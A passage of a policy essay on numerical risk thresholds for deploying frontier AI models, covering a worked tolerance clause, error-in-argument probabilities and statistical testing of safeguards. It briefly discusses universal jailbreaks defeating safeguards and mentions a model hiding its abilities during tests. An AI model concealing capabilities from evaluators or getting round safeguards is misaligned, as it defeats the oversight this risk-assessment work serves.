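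Comparable numerical estimates also make it possible to add risks up, which ratings such as "low" do not allow. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Numerical estimates would not settle that question.

### Reasons not to

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on how many people want to do harm and what resources they have. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the difficulty goes beyond assigning probabilities to known events, because nobody can list all the events that matter.

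*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching also had no large statistical trials to support them. When decision-makers cannot avoid a choice, they often have to rely on rough, disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion because they have nothing better. The same applies to releasing an AI model, which can go ahead even if nobody has estimated the risk.

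This is a good reason to make estimates, but a weaker reason to adopt a rule that depends on them. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, a rough estimate is enough. But if the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is below the limit. The decision to deploy then depends on whether the developer must show that the risk is below the limit or a regulator must show that it is above.

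A numerical limit also gives the developer a reason to report a low figure. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an honest estimate, the product of three factors, is 1 in 2,000. If the staff halve each factor, which would be easy to defend when the evidence is thin, the estimate falls to 1 in 16,000 and the model passes. Banks chose convenient models even with far better data, and no backtest would catch the error in a developer's estimate. NASA's managers also gave a low figure for the shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that they put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Because the managers had given a number, Feynman could show how badly wrong it was.

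Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. This is a problem because comparison is one of the main benefits of stating a number. Publishing a range helps, but the final pass-or-fail decision discards it.

Some critics object to setting any risk threshold for general-purpose models. They argue that a model, like electricity, has countless uses that its developer can neither foresee nor be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues respond with a narrower claim, that the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company adapted the model before the harm occurred, because then nobody else could be held accountable.

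### Informing decisions without making them

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues took a middle position between these arguments. They preferred to use risk thresholds indirectly, mainly to help set capability thresholds, but wanted risk thresholds to play a more direct part if estimates became more reliable.

Many experts seem to hold similar views. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions and 0.56 for using them to set capability thresholds. It was exactly zero for automatically withholding a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because respondents distrusted the risk estimates. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made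 the answers more favourable.

Estimates have improved since then, though not enough to justify an automatic rule. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives six steps for building a risk model whose results a developer or regulator can compare with a threshold. It also suggests using such models to find the largest sources of uncertainty, so evaluators know what to test next. But the detailed models so far mostly concern cybercrime, and in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still considered risk modelling for frontier AI to be at an early stage.

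The other half of the argument, that capability thresholds are attractive because developers can test for capabilities, has weakened more. By 2026 the best tests for some dangerous abilities could no longer distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. That depends on how much risk remains, which a capability test does not measure.

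The middle position therefore still seems right about automatic rules, but it now gives risk estimates too small a role. Since current risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, their estimates could reasonably have a one-sided effect. An estimate above the limit would be a good reason to hold a model back, but a developer whose estimate was below the limit would still have to meet separate requirements for tests and safeguards.

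### Who may set the limit

Choosing a limit means deciding how much danger other people should face. Developers know most about how much danger there is, but that gives them no special authority to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

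The experts in the 2024 survey were more doubtful about governments acting alone:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That matters less if the panel only chooses the limit, since people can say what chance of a reactor accident they would accept without understanding how the reactor works.

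Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, compare AI with food and medicines, where governments stopped letting manufacturers be the only judges of safety. They doubt that industry bodies can judge safety independently, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

There is also a practical reason for a public authority to set the limit. No company can work out its own share of the acceptable risk, because it does not control how many competitors there are or how much risk they take. If society will accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from all sources and there are ten developers, an authority could give each a share of 1 in 10,000. Aviation regulators divided their total in this way among 100 possible failures.

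A regulator's risk tolerance can still be poorly justified. European officials chose the 99.5% confidence level for insurers largely from precedent, without weighing the harm an insurer's failure causes. But a court or legislature can ask a regulator to explain its choice, and customers can't do the same with a developer.

### When the excluded outcome is extinction

Suppose a rule requires a 99.9% probability that a model will cause fewer than 1,000 deaths a year. One model has a 0.05% chance each year of killing 2,000 people, and another has the same chance of killing all eight billion. Both pass, but the expected number of deaths is one a year for the first and four million a year for the second.

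Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains why this tail tends to be heavy when people understand a danger poorly. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and an analyst sees a 90% chance that the standard deviation is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 3. The chance of a loss above 6 is about one in a billion in the first case and 2.3% in the second. The overall chance is about 1 in 440, and almost all of it comes from the second case. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, with no firm upper bound on it, the tail is heavy enough to make the expected loss of welfare infinite under common economic assumptions.

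An analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution at some point and still capture what matters, but Weitzman argues that this is not assured when the tail is fat. To get a finite answer in that case, someone has to put a value on the survival of civilisation, and the recommended policy depends heavily on that value.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's result requires a very fat tail and an unlimited aversion to disaster. Under Weitzman's assumptions, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Societies accept tiny risks of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive. Evidence can also make a tail thinner. Weitzman roughly estimated a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C, including warming from gases released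 by thawing soils. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, using a narrower definition that leaves out some of those releases.

Nordhaus suggests testing whether a decision changes when rarer events are included. A building code might consider only earthquakes that happen at least once in 100 years, and keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. The regulator then repeats the analysis for rarer earthquakes, such as the 1,000-year and 10,000-year ones. These can be ignored if the distance hardly changes, but not if it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres. Many AI releases could fail this test. Deaths among people now alive have an upper bound, so the expected number is finite, but a release that looks worthwhile at the 99% level might still look indefensible at 99.99%.

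Nordhaus also points out that the worst outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision can affect them. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, holding one back may barely change the chance of extinction. Developers use this argument themselves, but it is a reason to set limits for every developer, not to ignore the worst outcomes.

Repeated exposure to a small risk is a separate problem. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and several colleagues use the word "ruin" only for losses from which nobody can recover. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that precaution should be decisive for risks of collective ruin, because a small chance of ruin, taken often enough, becomes almost a certainty. For other risks, people can weigh precaution against benefits. A yearly chance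 of 1 in 200 becomes about 39% over a century. Europe can accept that for one insurer because other insurers can take over its customers. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1% over a century.

The argument assumes that the danger persists. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance levels off at about 2%. A short period of high risk could be less dangerous than a long period of moderate risk, so a yearly limit on extinction risk makes little sense without an estimate of how many years it will apply.

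Taken literally, a ban on any chance of ruin would forbid almost everything. In a related puzzle that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", someone could justify any demand by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable the threat. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair for estimates of 10% or even 1 in 1,000, but it would not help with a claimed risk of 1 in a trillion, where the quality of the argument for the risk matters more than the figure.

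### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

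P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

The total probability is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the developer's estimate, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the developer improved the calculation until its estimate was 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected maximum of eight because its designers had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. In one AI example, Anthropic discovered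 that when it assessed the risk of weapons misuse, its filters had not covered contractors.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State, opened, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating matter able to destroy the Earth was below 1 in 500 million a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this, and the corrected risk was still tiny.

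One physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but the true risk can be above an estimate of one in a million by far more than it can be below it. They add that even if their own argument is 90% likely to be wrong, a report's figure of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million.

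The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability is for a collider. In the AI example, lowering it from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total risk from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 91,000, while raising it to 10% increases the total to about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could get almost any answer by choosing this number, so the formula is more useful for identifying what evidence would make a very low figure believable than for producing the figure.

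A second, independent argument helps much more than a more precise calculation. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 500,000. If half of the flaws affect both arguments, it falls only to about 1 in 20,000. Two arguments about an AI model could easily share a flaw, for instance if both assume that the model is not hiding its abilities during tests. An argument based on tests and another based on tight limits on what the model can access would be less likely to share one.

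Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it objectively. Finally, they suggest checking the argument against smaller and more common events, as insurance supervisors can. If a developer's risk model predicts 40 minor misuse incidents in a year and the developer finds 200, the model's estimate for catastrophes deserves little trust, though finding 40 would not confirm it.

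## A worked risk tolerance clause for a frontier model

The clause below illustrates what a developer or regulator would have to decide before stating a risk tolerance as a number. It is not a recommendation, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

> 1. A catastrophe is an incident, or a series of linked incidents, that directly kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world.
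> 2. The developer may deploy a model only if the use of all its deployed models over the next 12 months would raise the probability of a catastrophe, during those months or later, by at most 1 in 10,000.
> 3. The developer must measure this increase against a world with no general-purpose AI newer than the end of 2023.
> 4. The mean of the developer's estimate must be within the limit, and the developer must be at least 95% confident that the true increase is within it.
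> 5. To account for causes of harm outside its risk model, the developer must add at least 1 in 50,000 to its estimate.
> 6. The developer must repeat the estimate every six months, and after any serious incident or major change to a model. If the result exceeds the limit, the developer must tell the regulator within two days, start no new deployment, and either meet the limit within one month or restrict access until it does.
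> 7. Meeting this limit does not replace any other required test or safeguard.

Because of item 7, an estimate above the limit blocks a release, but one below it does not by itself permit a release.

### The harm

The clause counts deaths because they are easier to count than most other harms, though a drafter could add a limit on financial losses. If the clause counts only the deaths that the developer's models add, the limit applies at the 99.99% quantile over one year.

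This is lax by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British regulators treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. However, those limits cover narrower activities than a company's worldwide operations.

A drafter who cannot put a figure on the severity could describe a scenario instead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of at most a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The scenario is easy to picture, but "damage" could mean a local power cut or a national blackout. The 10% limit is also 1,000 times the limit in the clause.

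The clause as drafted treats 1,000 deaths and a billion deaths alike. A second limit for larger catastrophes would correct this. The Dutch nuclear regulator makes its limit 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. On that scale, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 billion. A limit of 1 in 10 million would keep the expected number of deaths the same as at the first limit. Nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to check whether a model meets either limit, so a second limit would have to rely mainly on engineering rules, such as a ban on single points of failure.

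### The period and the baseline

A 12-month period suits yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon. The clause therefore limits the risk from a year's use and counts any resulting harm, whenever it occurs. This does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot end its use after a year. For such a model, the drafter should count all future use.

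The baseline is more contested. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines that developers could use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent in specifying whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, treats the choice as an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

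Suppose two developers offer equally capable models and an attacker could use either. If the baseline includes existing models, neither developer counts as raising the risk, because the attacker could have used the other model. The usual legal test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the model, gives the same result. Neither developer's estimate then includes an attack that AI made possible, whereas both would include it if the baseline were fixed at the end of 2023.

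A fixed baseline also avoids what Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because each developer compares its model with the latest ones. GovAI found that some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they allow no increase in risk, so their baseline can't rise.

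The main drawback of the fixed baseline is that a developer might have to withhold a model even though customers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Estimates will also become less certain as more time passes since 2023. A drafter who finds this too harsh could move the date forward every few years, provided a regulator first decides whether the risk added since the old date is acceptable.

### Adding up deployments

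If the limit applied to each deployment separately, a developer could make 20 deployments that each just met it. If they are independent, the yearly chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.2%, or about 1 in 500

Over ten years, that comes to about 2%. The yearly chance would be lower if the deployments shared a weakness, such as a flaw in a filter they all use, because several would then tend to fail together. But simultaneous failures could make the resulting catastrophe worse.

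A limit for each deployment would also reward a developer for dividing one model among several services and counting each separately. The clause therefore covers all of a developer's models together. With 20 deployments, the average share is 1 in 200,000.

US regulators made a similar change for rocket launches when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic gas. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among risks. A company that wants a model to be better at coding might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other sources.

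Even with a limit on each developer, the total risk can grow as new developers enter the market, unless a public authority divides an industry-wide limit among them.

### Risks outside the model

Item 5 adds a fixed amount because a percentage would shrink with the estimate, while the chance that the calculation has left out an important cause would not. No developer can therefore report a total below 1 in 50,000.

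The figure of 1 in 50,000 is a judgement, but a regulator could compare it with experience. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments in connection with the safety margin that the Code of Practice requires. Suppose that six of 20 recorded incidents had causes that developers' risk models did not include. The modelled causes would then account for 70% of incidents, so a regulator could require developers to raise their estimates by about 43% or by 1 in 50,000, whichever is larger. That increase would probably still be too small if unexpected causes are more common among catastrophes than among minor incidents.

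### One estimate, three answers

Suppose that a developer with no other models wants to release one that could help people make biological weapons. Its best guesses are that ten people a year will make a serious attempt to use the model this way, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, and that anyone who does so has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe they could not have caused otherwise. The result is

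10 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

None of these figures is well known. The developer thinks each could plausibly be much higher, with a 95th percentile about 14 times its median. If the three are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of the product is about 100 times its median, or 1 in 1,000. The mean follows from the spread:

σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00001 × 50 = 5 in 10,000

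| Statistic | Estimated yearly probability | Within the limit of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Mean | about 5 in 10,000 | No |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | No |

Adding 1 in 50,000 for unmodelled risks does not change any of these results. A lognormal distribution gives a tiny weight to impossible probabilities above 100%, but capping them at 100% lowers the mean only to about 4.8 in 10,000.

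The same estimate can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which statistic the rule uses. The choice of statistic also affects the developer's incentives. A rule based on the median would give the developer no reason to investigate the bad cases, because the 95th percentile could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 without changing the decision.

The mean gives the developer a strong reason to rule out the worst cases, because nearly 90% of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution. But it also rewards small adjustments to that part of the distribution. If the developer lowered the 95th percentile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 and left the median alone, the mean would fall to about 1 in 19,000 and pass. Experts on AI misuse often disagree by more than a factor of five, so an outsider would struggle to show that such a change was wrong.

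A limit on the 95th percentile is easier to meet when the range of estimates is narrower, whether because of better evidence or overconfident experts. It also ignores how bad the top 5% of cases could be. The clause limits both the mean and the 95th percentile so that a developer can't pass by exploiting the weakness of one. This is strict, so a drafter who worries more about holding back useful models could limit the mean alone.

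To pass both tests after the addition for unmodelled risks, the developer would have to lower the 95th percentile of its own estimate to 1 in 12,500. It could do this with better evidence, or with safeguards that made every possible value 12.5 times smaller.

### From the limit to tests

A developer can't check its risk tolerance directly by running a model for 10,000 years and counting the catastrophes, so Campos and colleagues propose translating the tolerance into measurable quantities. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get through. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. A risk model connects the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, so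 that any two determine the third.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must maintain a specified level of security against theft. This is supposed to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level of security, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capabilities and risk are still difficult to establish.

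The biological example shows how the pairs could work. With ten serious attempts a year, the limit of 1 in 10,000 gives these thresholds:

| Chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe once safeguards fail | Highest acceptable failure rate for safeguards | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

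Experts would have to decide which laboratory tasks a model must complete before it belongs in each row. The developer could then test the model on those tasks and know how strong its safeguards had to be. The table treats the first column and the number of attempts as certain and leaves out the addition for unmodelled risks, so the real thresholds would be stricter.

If the number of attempts doubled to 20 a year, every failure rate in the table would have to halve, even if the model stayed the same. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also monitor risk indicators outside the model, such as criminals' growing use of language models.

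### Thirty thousand trials

The last column of the table uses the same reasoning as the nuclear "95/95" standard, with a much higher quantile level. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simplest version of this method assumes the same chance of failure in every trial. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, the number of failure-free trials must be

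n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total. Good safeguards can also fail the test by bad luck. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends setting limits on both kinds of error, passing a bad system and failing a good one, before choosing the number of trials.

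A successful test would change the decision in the example. Suppose the developer cautiously treats 1 in 10,000 as the true failure rate and leaves its other two estimates unchanged. The 95th percentile then falls to about 1 in 23,000, or 1 in 16,000 after the addition for unmodelled risks, and both it and the mean pass. Three thousand trials would not be enough, because they could only show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

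But each trial has to represent a serious attempt, not a single question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as more than two weeks' work by a novice. Thirty thousand trials of two weeks each would take more than 1,100 years of work. Automated attackers would be faster, but they might all miss the same weaknesses.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent, which is reasonable for identical machine parts but not for people trying to defeat a safeguard. An attacker whose first 100 requests fail learns which wording came closest, so the next request is more likely to work. Attackers also share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that makes a model answer almost any question as if it had no safeguards. If each attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of discovering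 such a method, the developer's 30,000 trials would miss it 55% of the time, but a million attempts by users after release would almost certainly find it. If someone then published it, the failure rate could rise from 1 in 50,000 to nearly 100%.

Repetitive tests create a similar problem. If the 30,000 trials are rewordings of 300 requests, they may provide little more information than 300 trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not match the distribution of conditions in its model of real use. More tests of the same kind would not correct this mismatch.

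Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effort needed to defeat the safeguards instead. The developer pays skilled testers to get harmful requests answered and records how long they need, including time lost when the developer bans their accounts. It then estimates how many real attackers would give up before spending that long. Testing continues after release, because far more people are then looking for weaknesses. This method is closer to how attacks happen, but it still requires estimates of how many people will try and how determined they are. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer could make all of them conservative.

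### Action on breach

The one-month deadline in item 6 comes from the same safety case, which calls the choice arbitrary. In a simulation, the estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans, so a one-month deadline was short enough.

How quickly the developer must act depends on how long an attack takes. In the biological example, if every safeguard failed, the yearly probability of a catastrophe would be 10 × 0.001, or 1%. If attacks took no time to prepare, less than four days without safeguards would use up the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. For cyberattacks, which can take days or less, a drafter should require the developer to restrict access immediately after a general failure of safeguards. The one-month deadline could still apply to slower changes, such as new evidence that more people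 are attempting an attack.

The developer must also notice the breach, so item 6 specifies when to repeat the estimate. The *Safety & Security Chapter* has a similar list of triggers, including near misses, new tools that extend what a model can do, and better testing methods. It also requires the developer to list in advance the conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, which would be a useful addition to the clause. For example, a developer that assumes ten attempts a year could commit to reopening the decision if it detected 15.

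Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit could require the developer to run more tests or notify a regulator, who might have a veto, instead of stopping new deployments. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, each with a response fixed in advance. For example, if the mean passed and only the 95th percentile failed, the developer might release the model to a few vetted laboratories while collecting more evidence. In the worked decision both fail, so even this softer rule would not allow a release.

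### The same facts under two other rules

Suppose the model in the example has crossed its developer's capability threshold for biology, the required safeguards are in place, and testers have failed to bypass them in 700 attempts. The decision would probably be different under the rules developers use now.

| Rule | Decision | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Release with the required safeguards | A higher test score that triggers stronger safeguards |
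| Qualitative safety case | Release, if reviewers accept the argument | A reviewer who finds a serious weakness in one of the claims |
| Illustrative clause | Hold the model back | Evidence or safeguards that bring the mean and the 95th percentile within the limit |

The capability threshold is the easiest to apply, which is why the Frontier Model Forum regards it as an effective compromise while risk estimates remain uncertain. But once the required safeguards are in place, the deployment decision does not depend on how many people will attack the model or how often they will succeed. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often apply such thresholds without a safety margin.

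The developer could write a qualitative safety case using claims like those of Clymer and colleagues without the numbers. It might argue that the model adds to the danger only by helping novices, that the testers are more skilled than those novices, and that staff will fix any new weakness within a month. Critics could then challenge specific claims, such as the claim that only novices matter. However, as with Anthropic's verbal ratings, reviewers with widely different estimates could all accept that the remaining risk is low. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

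Under this clause, uncertainty counts against release. Withholding the model may be the wrong decision, because the developer's median estimate is only a tenth of the limit and holding back a safe model deprives people of its benefits. But the developer can see which uncertainties matter and what evidence would change the result.

A regulator can combine these rules. The main claim in Clymer and colleagues' full safety case is already that expected harm stays below a threshold. A drafter could replace that threshold with the limit in the clause, use the safety case to explain why the estimate is credible, and use capability tests to decide when the developer has to prepare a safety case.
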